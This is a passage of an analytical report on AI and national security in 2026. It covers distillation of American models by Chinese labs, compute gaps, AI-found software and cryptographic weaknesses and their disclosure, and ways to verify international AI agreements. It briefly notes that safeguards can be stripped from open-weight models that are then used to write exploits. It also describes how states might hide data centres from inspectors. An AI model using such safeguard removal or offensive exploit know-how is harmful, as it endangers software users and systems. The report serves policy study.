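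Commentators disagree about how much of this ability Moonshot copied. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 writes exploits so much worse than American models. Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little to the model and credits Moonshot's own work on data and training. American companies' public models have safeguards against exploit writing, so a company distilling them would have few exploits to copy. That would fit the Decoder's explanation, but a shortage of computing power or a lack of interest in training the model for hacking could also explain the weakness.

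Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the government testers from using Kimi K3 to attack systems. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model or ban anyone from using it. Z.ai was more cautious in August and limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. By the end of October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to write working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

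### Computing power does not leak

A rival with a copied model still needs chips to run it and to train the next one. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI doubts that distillation and copied methods can make up for a gap that large, though it thinks they can narrow it severalfold.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Horinger should reach 141,000 in early 2028, about 12% of what Colossus 2 has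 now.

China has plenty of electricity for such sites but too few good chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. US export controls restrict Huawei's supply of chip-making equipment and fast memory. Smuggling would not close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

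Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that they will rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity, so comparing the two countries' largest sites understates what Chinese laboratories can use. But they could lose the rented chips quickly if the US government succeeds in blocking the rentals.

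More chips also help a state get more out of a model that its rival already has. If both use the model to find software flaws and one has ten times the chips, that state can search ten times as many programs and will find most of the flaws first. The state with fewer chips can still concentrate on a few important targets, since one flaw in the right program may be all it needs.

### Keep the model, sell it or build on it

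A developer that expects rivals to copy a new model can sell it quickly or keep it internal. An internal model can find flaws or help build the next model without giving rivals outputs to train on.

Suppose rivals would need eight months to match a model independently, counted from the day it is finished, but only four months from its release if they can distil it. A developer that releases it immediately has no equal on the market for four months. If it first uses the model internally for four months, rivals catch up in month eight, and it still gets four months of exclusive sales. In general, waiting h months leaves

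exclusive sales = the smaller of 4 and 8 − h months.

So the first four months of secrecy cost the developer no exclusive sales, though they delay the income. If distillation were impossible, an immediate release would bring eight months of exclusive sales, and each month of secrecy would lose one of those months. In this example, the threat of copying makes it cheaper to keep a model internal.

Strong competition shortens the time a developer can hold back a model. If another laboratory will independently match the model in five months, the developer can wait only one month before it starts to lose exclusive sales. A developer with large computing bills may not want to wait even that long.

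Companies may also withhold a model for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI points out that keeping the most powerful models internal, or selling them only to selected customers, would also make it hard for rivals to keep up through distillation. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the decision alone whether a company is motivated by safety, commercial advantage or both.

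### Could a lead grow?

Open-weight models have been catching up in some areas. UK AISI measured their lag in cyber abilities at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months by mid-2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. But Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of the V8 tests, which suggests that Amodei's estimate may still have been right.

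Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months because of export controls and action against distillation.

A lead could grow faster if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader has better models to do the research and more chips to run them on. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

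The usual estimates would understate a lead that speeds up the leader's own research. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level from how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the rival is four months behind and both improve by one unit a month. The leader's models then speed up its research to 1.5 units a month. After a year, the leader is 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 units ahead. It passed the rival's present level 10 / 1.5 = 6.7 months ago, so the usual estimate would put the lag at under seven months. But the rival needs ten months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader will have advanced further by then.

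If the leader sells access to the model that speeds up its research, rivals can use or distil that model to speed up their own. A leader that wants its lead to keep growing therefore has a reason to keep the model internal. Rivals can't distil a model they can't access, so stealing the weights may then be their fastest way to catch up.

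## What was done with the weaknesses that AI found in 2026?

A company that keeps its best model internal still has to decide what to do with the weaknesses the model finds. In April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was finding software flaws faster than people could fix them, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to handle the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December.

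### Project Glasswing

Until 2026, AI had found few previously unknown software flaws. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a report by the policy institute IAPS, the first such find came from a Google team in 2024, and the finds reported through most of 2025 numbered only in the single or double digits. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in open-source software. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

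Attackers and defenders both learned from the announcement that there were many flaws to find, but only members of Project Glasswing could use the model to look for them. The members included a few large technology companies and more than 40 other organizations, and Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for their use of the model. A member could search its own programs and learn of a flaw as soon as the model found it, while other software makers had to wait for a report from Anthropic or a member.

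Some of the makers outside the programme probably needed it most. IAPS found no sign that it included the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, whose controllers Stuxnet attacked. Organizations that run such equipment are slow to patch it. In one survey, only 15% installed patches at least once a month, and many blamed a lack of staff or the cost of stopping work. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, but Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, which made it too expensive for many volunteers who maintain free software.

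It is harder to establish how much better the model was, because most of the evidence came from Anthropic. In an outside test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview could not complete a separate simulation of an industrial site. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The increase from 500 flaws to thousands doesn't settle this, because the total also depends on how many programs Anthropic searched and how much computing power it used.

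Programmers had patched only 18% of the flaws that Anthropic reported, even after that share tripled from its July level. If the July count and the later one cover the same kind of flaw, the number of unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to nearly 1,900.

Meanwhile, attackers seemed to be getting faster. IAPS cites figures showing that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. If these figures group flaws by year of disclosure, they exaggerate the change. A flaw disclosed in 2018 would count even if attackers first exploited it years later, but one disclosed in 2026 could count only if they exploited it within four months. Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis to avoid a similar error.

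Glasswing members had a nine-week head start, which ended on 9 June when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The head start was long enough to find many flaws, but not to get every user to install the patches. The early study of Glasswing companies found no increase in zero-day attacks, so the backlog had not yet done visible harm there.

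### Publishing attacks on cryptography that nobody used

Anthropic had a much easier decision about its first cryptographic results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that Mythos Preview developed.

One attack was against HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that its designers had entered in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours, and about $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices, to find an attack that halved HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, this cut the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

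The other attack was against a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version attacked normally scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often remove some to see how much security margin it has. Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. But an attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion per second.

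Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June, gave US government and industry partners advance copies of its findings, and then published everything. Nobody had deployed HAWK or used seven-round AES, so criminals gained nothing they could exploit. NIST and the designers learned of HAWK's weakness before anyone depended on the scheme, which was the purpose of the competition.

The publication still helped rivals, because it showed that a model could do this kind of research and roughly how much the research cost. Anthropic and several universities also released a set of ciphers for testing other models. Developers can use these tests to find out whether their model is dangerous, but rivals can equally use them to measure their own progress.

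Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. It thought academics, companies and governments would have to answer that together, and hoped to start that discussion.

### What the companies and governments confirmed

The NSA gave its first public warning on 2 December. In a press release reproduced in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, it said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. It urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. It advised them to start by listing where they used older methods, and to prioritize equipment whose cryptography is hard to change after purchase.

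The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms. In a joint statement that day, the agency and two others said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a mathematician who was surprised by such a warning from the NSA and called it "quite rare".

Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the warning. They had received private briefings, according to *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he couldn't give all the details yet, but he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography might be affected. These are the two main public-key methods that post-quantum standards are meant to replace.

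Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also confirmed the discovery the next day. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid. He had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and he referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA.

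On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the warning referred to their findings. In a joint statement, they said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, but Anthropic probably made the later discovery after 28 July, because it said that day that the HAWK and AES attacks were the strongest it had found so far. It might then have needed time to confirm the discovery. Mythos Preview developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers spent nearly a month checking it, so a laboratory can hold a serious weakness for weeks before it knows whether it has anything to report.

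### What anonymous sources added

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement, which doesn't mention a pause.

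*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), however, reports that the administration asked the laboratories to pause but that it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei dates the private discussions to the summer, when the companies began telling the government that they were progressing faster than expected. He also writes that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is compatible with their statement that they had found weaknesses, since a weakness can make an attack easier without making it feasible. The attack on HAWK, for example, saved an enormous amount of work but left the larger versions out of reach.

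On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. If the pause began in October, it must have either allowed Anthropic to publish finished work or covered only some kinds of research.

The Reuters sources also described rules that the NSA had proposed to the companies. People doing sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry would need government security clearances, and companies would have to limit customers' ability to find weaknesses. The NSA was also considering requiring that it see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

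VandeHei reports that the government already has more influence than the public knew and that it has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He does not say which models or why, so it is unclear whether cryptography was the reason.

### Should the NSA control this research?

The NSA has not publicly argued for the proposed rules, but one argument for them is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work, which would be easier if many employees had access to it. The NSA also has experts who can judge how serious a weakness is. If it heard about a weakness first, it could warn the operators of vital systems before rumours spread.

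However, the NSA also breaks foreign codes, and a first look would give it time to use a weakness before anyone repaired it. The vulnerabilities equities process already gives the agency a central role when the government learns of a flaw in cryptography it has approved. The proposal would extend the agency's reach to discoveries that a company might otherwise take straight to the people affected. The December warning is some evidence that the NSA put defence first this time, since foreign governments can follow the same advice. But the NSA kept some of its advantage, because many targets will be slow to follow that advice and recorded messages will stay readable.

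Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government was right to decide who should see what code-breaking research, and when. He called such research a "huge national security issue". He described encryption as something of a special case, so he was not conceding that officials should control AI research in general. His company also has good reason to avoid a quarrel with a government that may be able to hold back its models.

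Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The US government tried to control advanced encryption in the 1990s and largely failed. Supervising three companies with huge data centres is probably easier than stopping people from copying software, but it does not restrict laboratories abroad. Soghoian's objection is strong against a permanent monopoly, but a delay of several months could still be useful if defenders used it to replace the weak cryptography.

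The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies were cooperating with the government but made clear that they saw a drawback in what it reportedly wanted.

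The pause would do the most harm if it stopped people from testing the replacements. Nobody had to repair any systems after the attack on HAWK, because Mythos Preview found the weakness before NIST had approved the scheme. The lattice papers raised a similar question about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST has already approved. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it had found no practical break but was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Everyone is now supposed to adopt these standards quickly, so any serious weakness in them would do much less damage if it were found this year than after the move.

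Clearances could also exclude many of the people best able to do the testing. American AI companies employ foreign experts, and one of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. The government could try to exempt research on post-quantum standards, though a technique that works on one kind of cryptography may help with another.

### Announcing a weakness without the method

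By December, outsiders had learned very different amounts about the three sets of findings:

| | Software flaws found with Mythos Preview | Attacks on HAWK and weakened AES | Weaknesses in cryptography in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who heard first | Glasswing members and the makers of the software | HAWK's designers, US officials and industry partners | The US government |
| Public told that weaknesses existed | 7 April | 28 July | 2 December |
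| Public told the details | Flaw by flaw, often through the patch | 28 July | Not yet |
| Repair needed | A separate patch for each flaw | None in systems already in use | Replacement of the affected cryptography |

Patching a software flaw usually reveals it, because attackers can study the patch. Cryptography is different because post-quantum standards already exist, and a bank that adopts them reveals nothing about how to attack the system it is leaving. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore keep their methods secret throughout the move, if nobody steals or rediscovers them. But replacing cryptography takes much longer than installing a patch.

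The government could have pushed harder for post-quantum cryptography without mentioning AI, because it had for years been urging people to adopt it because of the threat from quantum computers. In June, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) had announced deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for federal agencies to move certain uses of their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography. The deadlines gave the NSA an innocent reason to ask for faster adoption, much as a sighting by a patrol aircraft gave the British an innocent reason to attack a convoy.

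But people had heard warnings about quantum computers so often that another was unlikely to make them hurry. The secret was also getting out. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused work on possible breakthroughs. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) mentions online rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. VandeHei writes that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

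The warning prompted some defenders to replace their cryptography sooner. Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their plans, according to Reuters, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs forward by years. The two laboratories' decision also gives people who can't see the evidence some reason to take the weakness seriously. Replacing cryptography in a hurry is expensive, so the laboratories would be unlikely to do it for a weakness they considered trivial.

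Rivals also learned from the warning that a search would succeed, which can matter a good deal. In its first attempts on AES, Mythos Preview gave up, reporting that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. Anthropic's researcher had to keep telling it to look for new ideas. A foreign laboratory whose model gives up in the same way now has a reason to persist. Prince's advice and the choice of post-quantum standards as the remedy also showed rivals roughly where to look.

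Whether an announcement makes a particular organization safer depends on how much faster it moves. Suppose rivals have a constant chance of finding the weakness in any short period, and the announcement multiplies that chance by k. The organization would have replaced its cryptography in T₀ years, but after the announcement it does so in T₁. It is then less likely to be exposed if

k < T₀ / T₁.

For example, suppose rivals find the weakness at an average rate of 0.2 a year, and the announcement triples that rate. A technology company that would have finished in four years now finishes in six months. The chance that rivals find the weakness before it finishes falls from 1 − e^(−0.2 × 4) = 55% to 1 − e^(−0.6 × 0.5) = 26%. A hospital with little money finishes in six years instead of nine. Its risk rises from 83% to 97%, because saving three years doesn't make up for the faster search.

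So the announcement may protect the companies that helped to write it while leaving slower organizations worse off. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the move would be hardest for critical infrastructure and others with few resources. If governments want the benefits of a public warning without this harm, they probably need to pay for some of the slower organizations to move.

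If a rival already knows about the weakness, it learns little from the announcement and loses access whenever a target replaces its cryptography. The case for an early warning is therefore stronger when a hostile state is more likely to have secretly made the same discovery.

### The cost of being vague

The NSA's warning gave no details and came two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, so some readers connected the two. Otto's article described the warning as following those papers. Anyone who thought they were connected had a reason to delay, because the agency seemed to be recommending the standards that Anthropic had just weakened. Whitehouse told journalists on 3 December that the warning and the papers were unrelated, and the companies repeated this two days later.

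Some people overestimated the danger. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the government and the laboratories coordinated their statements on 5 December to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

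Officials could have prevented some of this by saying on the first day that the lattice papers were a separate matter. That would have revealed very little to rivals. Naming the affected algorithms would have helped defenders more, since they could have replaced those first, but it would also have narrowed everyone else's search for the weaknesses.

Private briefings can also make a vague warning believable. Cloudflare and the other companies could vouch for the danger without publishing the evidence. But after each briefing more people know something, and Sabin and Olson note that foreign states would immediately try to steal such a discovery.

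### How long can the method stay secret?

Two laboratories separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that such discoveries are not very hard for a laboratory with a good enough model. If each had a one in ten chance of success in that time, both would succeed one time in a hundred, compared with one time in four if each had an even chance.

This is limited evidence about other laboratories. The companies have not said that they found the same weakness, and they have similar models, read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. A third laboratory with a much weaker model might search for years without success. But the main barrier is access to a strong model, since the Anthropic researcher who directed the work on HAWK was not an expert in that kind of cryptography, and $100,000 is a small sum for a government. Withholding the method should therefore delay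 criminals and small groups for much longer than it delays a state with a comparable model.

The pause may not extend that time by much. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The comparison is a little misleading, because Anthropic could keep improving its models while not using them on ciphers. Even so, foreign companies remain free to search for weaknesses while American ones pause, and what they find will be harmless only if the weak cryptography has been replaced.

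If a model good enough to find these weaknesses existed in October 2026, and rivals were seven months behind, they could have a similar one in May 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The federal deadlines for important systems come at least two and a half years later.

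## Can AI agreements be verified when secrecy is valuable?

In 2026, the NSA reportedly requested a pause in cryptography research, but it applied only to American companies. An agreement with China could hold back laboratories in both countries, but each government would want evidence that the other was complying. Collecting that evidence might expose secrets that the inspected government has good reason to keep.

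### Why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons

Two rivals that both build up their forces often spend a great deal of money and end up no stronger relative to each other. Both should prefer an agreement to limit weapons, yet few rivals make one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a government could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. They argue that governments refuse because the inspectors would see more than they need to check compliance.

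Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, but reveal so little that the monitoring state would not be better off attacking or building weapons to exploit what it has learned. Sometimes satellites and spies provide enough information without inspectors. Otherwise the inspected state has to grant access, and more access makes cheating easier to catch but reveals more secrets.

In a simplified example, a state could try to build a banned weapon in secret, and each year's work has a 0.2 chance of success. The weapon would be worth 10 to it. The agreement is worth 4, which the state loses if it succeeds and reveals the weapon, or if inspectors catch it first. Let d be the chance that inspectors detect a year's unsuccessful work. Cheating doesn't pay if

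0.2 × 10 ≤ (0.2 + 0.8d) × 4, or d ≥ 0.375.

Suppose the agreement is worth 6 to the inspecting state. Attacking would be worth 5 without inspections, and what the inspectors learn adds 2d. The inspecting state will keep the agreement if 5 + 2d ≤ 6, or d ≤ 0.5, so any value of d between 0.375 and 0.5 will satisfy both governments. But if the weapons sites hold more secrets and inspections add 4d, d can't exceed 0.25. That is too low to deter cheating, so the governments can't make a deal.

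Coe and Vaynman's model implies that the two states could always agree if inspections revealed nothing except cheating. This holds even for a decisive weapon that one side could build quickly and the other would be slow to counter.

### Warships, missiles and Iraq

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so limits on air forces would have needed inspections. Britain resisted inspections because they would show how few military supplies it had, which its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

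In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realized that it could not safely accept the same inspections itself. The two sides later agreed on more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. This helped make possible the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles.

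Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at sites linked to Saddam Hussein's personal security, including his palaces. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, so he had reason to fear what inspectors would learn.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their theory may explain a smaller share, since other obstacles could also have prevented agreements. They argue that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the 2003 war, if the inspections had not endangered Saddam. But he might still have expected the Americans to keep trying to remove him. The missile treaty also has another possible explanation. Soviet leaders came to believe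 that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide incompetence, and leaders who already wanted a treaty would have found that easy to believe.

Better monitoring can't produce an agreement that one side doesn't want. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, blames the failure of arms control on incompatible goals, because the United States wants to preserve the international order and its rivals want to change it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, also starts by asking why adversaries negotiate at all, and then asks how they could enforce an agreement.

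### Why a stockpile of exploits is harder to inspect

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyberweapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look unlike anything civilians use. Inspection can also destroy a perishable advantage. A missile still works after an inspector has counted it, but an inspector who sees an exploit can have the flaw patched or copy the exploit for his own government. A government that opened its stockpile of exploits to inspectors could therefore lose all of it.

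Inspectors also can't tell how many copies of an exploit exist. A government could delete one in front of them and keep another on a memory stick. It could give up the exploit more convincingly by reporting the flaw to the software's maker, and the patch would prove that it had done so. But patches would not show how many other exploits the government had kept.

A government could give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each exploit it declares, a short number computed from the file that doesn't reveal its contents. Inspectors could later use the number to check whether a file had been declared, but they wouldn't know what the government had left out. A cipher break is even harder to verify, because it may exist only as a method that a few people remember.

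### Checking chips instead of secrets

Because of these difficulties, most proposals for AI agreements focus on the chips that train and run large models. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would limit AI training. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly what 1,000 H100 chips can do in a month, and monitor those above 10²². Governments could track new chips because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones or their memory.

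An inspector can check where a chip is by visiting it or asking for a live video tour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also describes a newer, less intrusive method, which measures how quickly the chip responds to a trusted computer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The method works only if nobody can copy the chip's secret key to another machine, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

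Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale uses of AI. They call these layers:

| Layer | What it would reveal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which models, code and data the chips used | Features that can resist a government; some existing chips may need replacing |
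| Taps on connections between chips | The data that chips exchange | Suitable taps and a reliable way to match the data to the declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors | How much computing the chips did | Tamper-proof enclosures, trusted computers and tests for faked records |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | No new technology, but staff may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | A reliable way to detect lies |
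| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | No new technology, but outsiders may be unable to check the evidence |

Some of the technology exists in an early form. Nvidia and other companies offer chips that let one party run an agreed program on another's data without seeing the data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this technology in a trial with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could defeat the current versions.

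Inspectors would compare sensor readings with the developer's own records. If a data centre's power use implies 100 units of computing and the declared training accounts for 70, the developer has to explain the other 30. To check that the training happened as declared, inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts on a computer that both sides trust. If the developer had faked 5% of the parts, rerunning 60 would expose at least one fake with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. The computer could report only whether the records passed, so inspectors wouldn't see the model.

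Relying on whistleblowers takes less preparation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying a US financial regulator that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Intelligence agencies may find violations too, but publishing the evidence may expose their sources, as Britain feared with the Zimmermann telegram.

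### Data centres that nobody declares

A government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, it will use a hidden one and face a 30% risk of being caught. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, but does not try to find undeclared groups.

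Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually find a site with at least 10,000 H100s because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The estimate for large sites comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government actively hiding a site might conceal more than 10,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site approaching 100,000. Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

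Chip records would narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of the remaining owners but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

### Proving a claim without revealing the secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace the idea to Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues in the 1980s.

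Suppose a host wants to prove that two sealed boxes contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. Each box contains 37. The host secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two bags. The inspector chooses at random which bag to empty into which box, then counts the marbles in each box. Both totals are 100. The host would have filled the bags to reach 100 whatever the starting number, so the inspector learns nothing about the 37.

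Now suppose the host has secretly taken seven marbles from the second box. To hide this, he must put 70 marbles in one bag and hope that the inspector empties it into that box. Half the time the inspector will choose the other bag and get totals of 93 and 107. If they repeat the test five times with newly filled bags, the host has only about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of escaping detection every time.

Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applied the same idea to nuclear weapons. Inspectors need to know that a warhead is genuine before its owner dismantles it, but they must not learn its design. Earlier systems measured the design and hid the measurements with electronics that either side might tamper with.

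According to Glaser and Goldston (2015), the host secretly loads sets of detectors with the "negative" of a neutron image of a reference warhead, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on which warhead. Neutrons passing through a matching warhead fill in the rest, so every detector ends up with about the same count. If someone has removed material from the warhead, the counts differ.

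The 2014 results came from calculations, not tests on real warheads. The inspector also needs another reason to believe the reference warhead is genuine. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, a 2016 study from MIT, describes a related method that protects the design without electronics or software.

A similar proof might show that a training run stayed within an agreed limit, or that a model failed a hacking test, without revealing the model. A government could in principle also prove that it had a working exploit without handing it over. But the proof would cover only that exploit, so it could not show that the government had no others.

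Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that even simple pass-or-fail results could reveal when a laboratory trains its models if an adversary combined a series of them with satellite images, power use and hiring records. Better AI would make this analysis easier. A government that feared such analysis might release less data, which would make its rival less confident and more likely to demand access.

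Governments also have to decide how certain they need to be that others are complying. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

### What chip monitoring would miss

Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Finding a valuable weakness can take far less computing. The computing for Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices, which would pay for 50,000 chip-hours if renting a chip cost $2 an hour. A small project of the kind these layers could check, with 2,000 chips running for three months, would use about 4.4 million chip-hours, so the attack would have needed only about 1% as much computing.

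Research on new training methods can also be small-scale. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100s. Researchers often need larger experiments to confirm that an idea works, and inspectors are more likely to notice those. But a narrow system for attacking one kind of cipher might never require work on that scale.

A permitted general model can also make a dangerous discovery. Inspectors could check what the model produces, but if they read its exploits, they would learn secrets the agreement was supposed to protect. A trusted computer could scan the output instead and report only whether it included an exploit. But finding an exploit would not prove a violation, because defenders also write exploits to test their systems.

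Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, because anyone who has downloaded one can run it on undeclared chips. As methods improve, developers will also need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defences before their abilities spread.

### Promises about conduct

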